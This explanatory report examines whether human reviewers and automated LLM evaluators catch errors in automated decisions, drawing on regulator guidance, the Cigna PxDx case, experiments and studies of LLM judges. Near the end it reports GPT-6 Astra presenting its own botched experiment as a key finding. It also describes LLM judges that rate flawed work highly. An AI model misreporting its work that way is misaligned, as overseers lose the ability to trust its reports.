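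A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the system. The reviewer should be able to decide the case without the system, and should know roughly how the system reaches its results and how often it is wrong. If one person cannot know both, as may happen in medicine, the Dutch authority suggests using a team. It also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not accept results uncritically.

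Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that some respondents to the Dutch consultation thought no one can meaningfully review a model that nobody can explain. This seems too sweeping for benefits decisions, because a caseworker can work out entitlement from the payslips and the rules without understanding the model. The objection is stronger for predictions. If a tool puts a suspect's risk of reoffending at 70 per cent, an officer cannot tell from the file whether it should have been 40.

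No regulator has set a minimum time per case. The Dutch authority says the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets that leave reviewers too little time. Its consultation text cites research on social media moderators who had only a few seconds for each post. The researcher found it hard to call them decision-makers. The caseworkers in the example have less than ten minutes per claim, which may be enough for a pensioner with one source of income but far too little for a self-employed person who has moved house twice.

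Independence is harder to check than time, because a reviewer who has adopted the system's view may sincerely believe it is her own. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed this problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). According to Crick, the committee does not accept that having a human in the loop is enough, and says the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations do not change the law, and the government had not responded by 17 November 2026, three days after its deadline.

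The order in which reviewers see information can weaken their independence. If a caseworker first sees a red label reading "possible fraud", she may interpret the rest of the file in that light. The Dutch authority suggests having reviewers sometimes decide a case before they see the system's result. It also warns about pressure from the organisation, such as an insurance intermediary telling its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. That pressure could keep reviewers from judging claims on their merits even if the software had no influence on them.

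Reviewers must be able to use their authority in practice. In another Dutch example, a manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but no one has told her how to change the record. Poland's employment service had a more serious problem. Its staff could correct the profile that an algorithm assigned to a jobseeker, but they rarely did. According to their handbook, the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check. An organisation should avoid punishing a reviewer merely because she overrode the system and turned out to be wrong. The Dutch authority does not ask organisations to ignore wrong decisions, though, because they still have to be able to check the quality of reviews.

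A reviewer can also end up being held responsible for wider choices, such as which system to buy. Respondents to the Dutch consultation added that her involvement can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone else to account. The Dutch authority wants final responsibility to stay with the organisation.

The ICO requires even a well-equipped reviewer to be involved in each decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. In an ICO example that meets the requirement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. The ICO also expects the organisation to keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

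### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

The ICO examined how UK employers use automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

The tools analyse applications or skills tests and score each candidate on how well they fit the job. Hiring managers then look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select people for the next stage. Employers argued that this selection was meaningful human involvement. But when there were many applications, managers tended to focus on the highest scores, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to review the scores or answers of weaker candidates.

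In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open everyone's answers and knows from her training that she should review every score. She reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before clicking the button to reject them. The ICO still classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions.

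The same recruitment round can therefore contain decisions with and without meaningful human involvement, and an employer cannot defend a rejection by describing how carefully it chose the winner. If 1,000 people apply and the manager properly considers 50 of them, only an automated process has assessed the other 950, who are also the people most likely to complain. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported that they automated rejections entirely.

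### What an override rate can prove

An organisation accused of rubber-stamping might want to cite its override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends tracking this rate as a simple starting point for further investigation. The rate proves little on its own, because it depends on the quality of both the system and the reviewer.

Four versions of the benefits office illustrate the problem. Each handles 10,000 claims a month, and all figures are illustrative.

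| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful caseworkers, current system | 200 | 160 | 40 | 2.0% |
| Caseworkers who override at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 2.0% |
| Careful caseworkers, improved system | 20 | 16 | 41 | 0.6% |
| Hurried caseworkers, current system | 200 | 57 | 0 | 0.6% |

The first two offices have the same override rate, but one corrects 160 errors and the other corrects four while creating 196 new ones. The last two also look identical from outside, but only four wrong recommendations get past the caseworkers with the improved system, compared with 143 in the hurried office.

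The override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share of correct outputs × share of those that reviewers overturn)

For the careful caseworkers and the current system, this is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.004, or about 0.02. An office that knows only this total cannot work out the catch rate. A low total may come from a good system, a passive reviewer or, as in Poland, a frightened one.

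A caseworker's override rate becomes more informative once the office has a separate estimate of the AI's error rate. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the office distributes claims at random, a caseworker with 1,000 claims a month should receive about 20 wrong recommendations. The chance that she receives none is about two in a billion, so if she never overrides anything, she is almost certainly missing errors.

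An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by planting misleading data or wrong recommendations in the caseworkers' queue and checking whether they object. The Dutch authority calls this mystery shopping. If caseworkers catch 40 out of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and the organisation has to remove any that get through before a claimant loses money. Monitoring can discourage staff from openly questioning the system, so managers need to explain that they are testing the review process and how they will use the results.

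Another test is to have caseworkers decide some claims without seeing the system's recommendation. They might differ from the system on 6 per cent of those claims, but override it on only 1 per cent of similar claims when they can see its recommendation (illustrative figures). The gap would show that the recommendation influences them. To find out whether it improves or worsens their decisions, somebody would have to establish the right answers for the claims where the caseworkers and the system differed.

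Such tests could matter in court. The Amsterdam judges had no example of the risk team contacting a driver before deciding whether to make a block permanent. An office with a system that makes few errors may have few overrides to show, but it could still produce the results of tests with planted errors and the notes from individual files.

### Cost and vagueness

Businesses can reasonably object that a real review of every decision removes much of the benefit of automation. As an illustration, if a proper review takes 25 minutes, the benefits office needs about 4,170 hours a month for its 10,000 claims. If each caseworker works 150 hours a month, the office needs 28 caseworkers instead of ten. The ICO accepts that the purpose of recruitment tools is to reduce human labour.

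UK employers can usually avoid most of this cost by openly choosing solely automated decisions and offering review on request. EU law restricts this option more tightly. Employers who choose human involvement instead must provide it for every candidate. But review on request works only if people know they can ask for it. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

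Reviewing everything superficially is the worst choice, because the organisation pays its reviewers, catches few errors and may still be making solely automated decisions without the notices and appeal routes that would make them lawful.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Respondents to the Dutch consultation asked for clearer definitions, practical examples and an explanation of the document's legal status. In the United States, Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* finds bills that call for "oversight", "significant oversight", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". These bills often don't make clear whether a person must make the original decision or only hear an appeal.

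A fixed number would give businesses more certainty, but it would be easy to satisfy without reviewing anything. Caseworkers could leave each file open for ten minutes, or overturn every fiftieth recommendation. The broader tests at least make the extreme cases predictable. An employer should know that a glance at a red candidate is too little, and that an HR manager who studies the attendance record before issuing a warning has done enough. Neither the rulings nor the guidance settles the cases in between, such as the amber candidate whose answers the manager skims for a minute. To defend such a decision, an employer will need a record, made at the time, of what the manager opened and why she agreed with the score.

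## How often do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

How often human reviewers catch mistakes depends on the task, the reviewer and how often the system is wrong, so there is no general catch rate. In experiments, people who see an AI's advice usually do better than people working alone, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Workplace records seldom show how many errors reviewers missed, though some show that reviewers barely examined the outputs.

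### The assumption behind oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that they all assume people can oversee an algorithm effectively, and that most of the research contradicts this.

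Human reviewers sometimes trust a system too much and sometimes override it badly. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the risk scores they receive, typically to detain defendants whom the tool would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green argues that these departures make the results worse.

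He adds that ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe and shifts blame from an agency's leaders to its front-line staff. He proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works and obtain public approval before adopting an algorithm. Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

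Much of Green's evidence concerns policing and criminal justice, where an official often has no way to look up the right answer. A caseworker in a benefits office who compares a stated income with payslips has an easier job, so Green's conclusion may be too pessimistic for that setting.

### What experiments have found

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored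 gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the grades could lead them to discriminate. They still followed the generic model as often as others followed the fair one, and their choices shifted against women and Italians.

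The professionals often overrode the generic model, but this did not remove its bias. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

The payments may explain part of this result. Professionals earned more when the applicant they chose performed well, and most would have maximized their earnings by always following the model, whether it was the fair or the generic one. Anyone who rejected discriminatory advice therefore risked earning less. Real employers can create similar pressure. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

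*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

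The analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two was better alone. For decisions between fixed options, such as granting or refusing a claim, the shortfall was 0.27.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination underperformed it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People classified 81 per cent of bird images correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. On detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent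 alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone.

These scores also set limits on the catch rate. In the bird task, the AI made 27 errors per 100 images, and 10 errors remained after people made the final decision, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, or 63 per cent. In the hotel task, errors rose from 27 to 31, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

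Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes LLMs, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of AI alone, and in these, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. This shortfall is no smaller than it was with older systems. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

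The 2026 analysis covers many kinds of joint work with generative AI, not only checking its output, so an office cannot use the averages to estimate what share of errors a caseworker would find in a finished summary or letter. Millions of users have easily spotted factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, according to an article in The Parliament Magazine, but nobody counted the errors those users missed.

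### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Outside experiments, organisations seldom know which of their decisions were wrong. Their records are more likely to show how often reviewers agreed with a system or how long reviews took. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. On its own, this figure is as ambiguous as an override rate. Very short review times are harder to reconcile with careful review.

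The American health insurer Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software checks whether the treatment on a claim matches a diagnosis for which the company considers it necessary. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents reported by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023.

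One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was among the patients affected. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand without further review.

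Cigna disputes the report. In a published reply, the company says that PxDx just matches codes and uses neither algorithms nor AI. It says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94 per cent of the claims go through automatically. It adds that the check does not stop anyone from getting care, because it comes after treatment, and that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

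Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to what its reviewers could find. A doctor who never opens the file cannot discover a good reason for a test if the codes omit that reason. But we cannot calculate a catch rate from this case, because the documents do not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and some may have been simple coding mistakes. ProPublica later reported that Cigna's Medicare Advantage customers appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. However, advance approval is a different process, and people probably appeal more often when they have a strong case.

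Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case for three of the six plaintiffs in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had submitted evidence that their claims never went through PxDx, and they offered nothing to counter it.

Other claims went ahead. Under the health plans, a medical director had to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met that requirement. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected a reading of the plans that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge was deciding whether the complaint could proceed, and had not yet established what the doctors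 did.

Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed filing arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 on whether the case can cover other patients.

### What a 70 per cent catch rate leaves behind

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office read all 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and catch 70 per cent of the errors (all figures for the office are illustrative). They find 140 errors and miss 60. They also have to read 9,800 correct recommendations, or 70 for each error they find.

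| Catch rate | Errors found | Errors missed | Correct files read per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 54 |
| 70% | 140 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 163 |

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each file and catches 70 per cent of errors, each error found takes about 12 hours of reading. That is a lot of time to spend correcting a payment that is slightly too high, but probably not an error that would leave a family unable to pay its rent.

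Caseworkers can also turn correct recommendations into wrong decisions. If they overturn 1 per cent of the correct ones, they create 98 new errors, and the office ends up with 158 wrong decisions instead of 200. Review lowers the total number of errors only if

error rate × catch rate > share of correct outputs × share of those that reviewers overturn

This assumes that caseworkers fix every error they catch. At the benefits office the left side is 0.02 × 0.70, or 0.014, so caseworkers do more harm than good once they overturn more than about 1.4 per cent of correct recommendations, at least if all errors count equally. The limit is higher when the system is less accurate. If it were wrong 27 per cent of the time, like the AI in the bird and hotel tasks, caseworkers could overturn almost 26 per cent of correct recommendations.

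### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept bad advice or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI-generated assessments. When the AI was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

Explaining an output can make reviewers less accurate. In another experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy dropped when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to follow. The wider evidence is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in their 2026 analysis people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation.

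The system's verdict also gives the reviewer a starting point, and people tend to adjust too little from one. Psychologists call this anchoring. A colleague's opinion could anchor a caseworker just as easily, so anchoring does not require special trust in computers. The system's output can also change which facts the reviewer considers important. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations in simulated rulings.

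Reviewers who are tired or short of time are more tempted to agree with the system. Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while rejecting it may require a written reason, and that extra effort matters more on the fiftieth file of the day than on the first. The EDPS cites aviation research indicating that people under time pressure are more likely to accept a computer's solution without looking for contradictory information. The advisers at Poland's employment service also had excessive workloads.

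Reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare, even if they are rested and have plenty of time. The EDPS calls this a well-documented problem in jobs that consist of supervising machines. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose job was to supervise the car, was watching a television show on her phone.

Each of the ten caseworkers at the benefits office receives about one wrong recommendation per working day. If the supplier improved the system to make only 20 errors a month, each caseworker would receive one every two weeks. If the caseworkers still caught 70 per cent of the errors, they would read about 713 correct files for each error found. Their catch rate would probably fall, however, so experiments in which the AI is wrong a quarter of the time may overstate how well people catch rare errors. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described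 the irony of automating a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asking the operator to check the machine.

Some reviewers see the error and let it pass. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the system, but if she overrides a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the system's classifications because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically generated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits between 2016 and 2019. Many employees passed these demands on without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Teaching such staff to recognise errors would not help much while their managers still wanted speed.

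### When people improve on the system

Green mentions an exception to his argument, an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect in a Pennsylvania county. The evaluation found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Michigan's fraud accusations were also wrong less often when a person had reviewed them, although that comparison was not controlled. Together with the bird task, these cases show that human review can remove a substantial share of a system's errors.

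The best-supported condition is that reviewers are better at the task than the system. Caseworkers may not be better than the system on routine claims if it is right 98 per cent of the time. They are more likely to be better on unusual claims, especially if they can find out things the system doesn't know. For example, a caseworker who phones a claimant may learn that the second adult at the address moved out last month.

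Dividing the work may also help. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, and the average result of those three was positive but too uncertain to rule out chance. In the much larger 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work performed better, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. Neither analysis shows that the division itself caused the improvement. In the benefits office, dividing the work could mean letting software check the sums while caseworkers establish who lives in the household.

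The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained that without feedback on how their decisions turned out, they could not judge the AI's performance or their own. Practice alone may not be enough, however. In an experiment by researchers who wrote in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

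### How an organisation can test its reviewers

Because results vary so much between tasks, the benefits office has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate rather than use one from radiologists or bird-watchers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of overseers' performance as ways to check whether oversight complies with the EU's AI Act.

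A checklist might cover whether reviewers have been told about automation bias, have had adequate training and have a stop button. An office could meet all three requirements even if its caseworkers caught no mistakes. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, so warning and training reviewers may change little. A checklist can still identify arrangements that are bound to fail, such as a screen with no way to reject a recommendation, but it cannot show whether reviewers notice when they should reject one.

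Langer and colleagues suggest having the overseers work with the system for a set period and recording whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The benefits office could compare decisions made with and without the AI's recommendation on a few hundred past claims for which senior staff have worked out the right answers. It should also score the AI alone on the same claims. Otherwise it might see that its caseworkers are more accurate with the AI's help and not notice that the AI is even more accurate alone.

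People often try harder when they know they are taking part in a study, so the office also needs to measure how many errors reviewers catch on ordinary working days. Secretly planting errors is much quicker than waiting for real ones, because at an error rate of 2 per cent the office would have to decide about 2,500 claims afresh to collect 50 errors. Airports routinely do this with software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them.

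The planted errors should stay rare. If a tenth of the files in the queue were suddenly wrong, caseworkers would become more alert and the office would overestimate its normal catch rate. Even one planted error per caseworker per day would double the number of errors each one sees.

The office can use the same method to test which of two working arrangements is better. For example, five caseworkers could keep the current screen while five others use a new one. If the true catch rates were 70 and 80 per cent, the office would need about 290 planted errors in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At one planted error a day per caseworker, this would take about three months, or longer if caseworkers differ widely in skill.

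The results should also go back to the reviewers. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The airport software does this automatically, so the test also serves as training.

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is expensive. It requires people who know how to design and interpret studies, and small organisations may not have any. The findings may not apply to another task. It is also unclear how often an office should repeat the test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest that an organisation start with a checklist and run an experiment only where the answers are not clear enough. That would save money, but an office with good paperwork and inattentive reviewers could pass the checklist and never run the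 experiment.

Unfair treatment is harder to test for than a miscalculated income, because the office must decide what counts as unfair before it can plant an unfair recommendation. There are several definitions of fairness, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

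## How far can one automated evaluator be trusted?

How far an organisation can trust an automated evaluator depends mostly on the task. Evaluators do well when they check something definite, such as whether an appeal arrived before the deadline. They do much worse at judging whether a legal argument or a piece of software is sound, and two recent studies found them far too generous at this. A headline figure such as "94 per cent agreement with human reviewers" can hide this weakness.

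### Comparing the evaluator with people

An organisation validates an evaluator by comparing the evaluator's verdicts with people's judgements on the same cases. Researchers often treat the human judgements as the gold standard, as *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) explains. At the benefits office, experienced caseworkers would decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's recommendation or the evaluator's verdict. The office would then run the evaluator on the same claims.

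Ideally, two caseworkers decide each claim separately, because their disagreements show how clear the standard is. If they agree on 90 per cent of claims, an evaluator that agrees with either one of them 90 per cent of the time does about as well as a colleague would.

The human labels can also be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026), an engineer who ran LLM judges on contracts and software for several months, describes a program that converted human reviewers' feedback into labels. If a certain phrase was missing from the record, the program labelled the contract compliant, even when the reviewer had written the opposite. When an AI system then correctly reported that an agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the judge marked the answer wrong.

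When errors are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort the results. Suppose an evaluator catches 60 per cent of the benefits office's 200 wrong recommendations and flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 correct ones. If the caseworkers who label the claims mark 1 per cent of the correct recommendations as wrong, they add 98 false errors to the 200 real ones. The evaluator would flag about 125 of these 298, so the office would measure a catch rate of 42 per cent instead of 60. All figures for the office are illustrative.

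### Agreement and missed errors

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the evaluator's verdict matches the correct one. With perfect labels, the same evaluator would catch 120 wrong recommendations and miss 80. It would pass 9,310 correct recommendations and flag 490. Its raw agreement would be 9,430 of 10,000 cases, or 94.3 per cent, even though it would miss two in five wrong recommendations. An evaluator that approves everything would reach 98 per cent and miss all 200 wrong recommendations.

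Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the evaluator flagged the same number of cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In the example, 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and the evaluator flags 6.1 per cent of all recommendations. Chance agreement is therefore 0.061 × 0.02 + 0.939 × 0.98, or 0.9214. Kappa is (0.9430 − 0.9214) / (1 − 0.9214), or about 0.27.

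| Evaluator | Catch rate | False flag rate | Errors missed | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 200 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Moderate | 60% | 5% | 80 | 94.3% | 0.27 |
| Strict | 90% | 15% | 20 | 85.1% | 0.16 |

Kappa gives a low score to the evaluator that approves everything, but it also ranks the strict evaluator below the moderate one, even though the strict one misses only 20 errors. Kappa counts a needless flag and a missed error equally, but a benefits office may not consider them equally bad.

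Kappa also changes with the share of errors in the test. If the office tested the moderate evaluator on 200 wrong and 200 correct recommendations, raw agreement would fall to 77.5 per cent and kappa would rise to 0.55, even though the catch rate and false flag rate stayed the same. A supplier could quote the 0.55 in good faith, and the office would still get 0.27 on its real claims. The office should therefore ask for the catch rate and the false flag rate, and find out which kinds of error the test contained.

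A catch rate estimated from a small random sample is very uncertain. In a sample of 500 claims, the office would expect about ten wrong recommendations. If the evaluator caught six of ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 per cent. Planted errors give a more reliable estimate, as they do for caseworkers. The office can also use human labels to correct the evaluator's scores.

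### The Polish exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take a multiple-choice test and then draft a judgment on a written case within two hours. The Public Procurement Office, which supports the Chamber, wanted to know how far LLMs could help with its work, so Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models attempt the 2025 exam. They report the results in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*.

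The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. They took the exam after the human candidates, under the same time limits. The researchers did not know the case in advance and did not correct the answers. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes and past rulings. The official examining committee marked their judgments by its usual standards, which require at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

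The researchers also had an LLM judge, GPT-4o, mark the three judgments. They gave it the correct legal analysis for comparison and a rubric taken from the committee's documents.

| Model | Substance (of 90): committee | Substance: LLM judge | Language (of 10): committee | Language: LLM judge | Total: committee | Total: LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
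| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three models, but the LLM judge gave them scores well above the pass mark. The judge's totals were within 5 points of each other, while the committee scored Bielik 29 points below GPT-4.1 and found parts of Bielik's judgment incomprehensible.

On language, the LLM judge was within a point of the committee for two of the three models. The largest gap was in the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every model 0 out of 30 and the LLM judge gave each 28. Bielik had merely repeated provisions from the exam question, Claude had cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 had relied on past rulings that were irrelevant or misapplied.

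The human examiners were also impressed at first. They noted that GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". They found its faults on a careful reading, whereas the LLM judge's comments were superficial.

Three scripts are too few to estimate a catch rate. An evaluator that caught half of all failing scripts would still pass three in a row one time in eight. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models are much stronger. The researchers tried only one judge and did not have it mark any human candidates, so the study does not show whether it would have given a good judgment a higher score than it gave these three. These limitations do not easily explain why the judge's totals were on average 63 points too high, even though it had the correct analysis to compare with. An evaluator at the benefits office would not have that analysis.

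### Style over substance

An automated evaluator can reward polished writing or tidy formatting over correct content. Wahi found this weakness in judges from a model family released in 2026, so it persists in newer models. The judges rated software from 1 to 5, and expert engineers rated the same code.

One program requested memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while the expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error message. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. Because the judge had identified the faulty code but treated the fault as a safety feature, telling it to check more carefully would probably not have helped. Wahi chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so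 they do not show how often it occurs.

A benefits recommendation can also look polished and be wrong. It might cite the right regulation, set out the household's income in a neat table and reach a clear conclusion, but count a one-off payment as monthly income. An evaluator that gives credit for the citation and the table could easily pass it.

Wahi's judges also sometimes failed answers they should have passed. One contract clause contained a stray semicolon and a forbidden 36-month term with automatic renewal. The AI system under test flagged the term and the renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. In another case, the system and the human reviewer agreed that a clause was invalid but explained it differently, and the judge failed the system because a particular phrase was missing. Errors like these would give caseworkers more needless flags.

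### Length and order

Some LLM judges favour longer answers, according to research that Karp and colleagues cite. In the Polish exam, Claude wrote the longest judgment, with more than 3,500 words. The committee called it "a collection of mismatched fragments", but the LLM judge gave it the highest total. This is consistent with a preference for length, although Claude's two-point lead over GPT-4.1 could easily be chance. The benefits office could test for this bias by adding sentences with no new information to some recommendations and checking whether the scores rise.

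When an evaluator compares two answers, its verdict can also depend on which one comes first. Al Masoud and colleagues list this position bias among the known reliability problems of LLM judges. A simple check is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and accept the verdict only if it stays the same. The bias hardly affects the benefits office, which has only one recommendation per claim.

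The order in which the evaluator writes its response may matter more there. An LLM writes its output piece by piece, so if the score comes first, the reasons that follow tend to justify it. Wahi had an evaluator give its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric. Its score then exactly matched the reference score on 28 of 54 software projects, up from 23, and the average gap between the two scores fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

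Four earlier attempts to improve the rubric had not raised the number of exact matches above the original 25, so the gain over the first version was only three projects. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 projects. The reference scores for the other 39 came from another AI model that Wahi had tuned to match the engineers, so part of the gain may be better agreement with that model. Asking for reasons first is still worth trying, because it takes almost no extra effort.

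### Preference for its own output

An evaluator may also favour text written by the same model. This is a bias only if the text is no better than the alternative, so a test for this bias needs an independent standard of quality.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results against what it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model that favoured its own work when grading such tasks could therefore approve something that Epoch would not accept from an employee.

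*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their responses so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It did not notice its mistake and presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If GPT-6 Astra had also checked the report, it might well have accepted that explanation.

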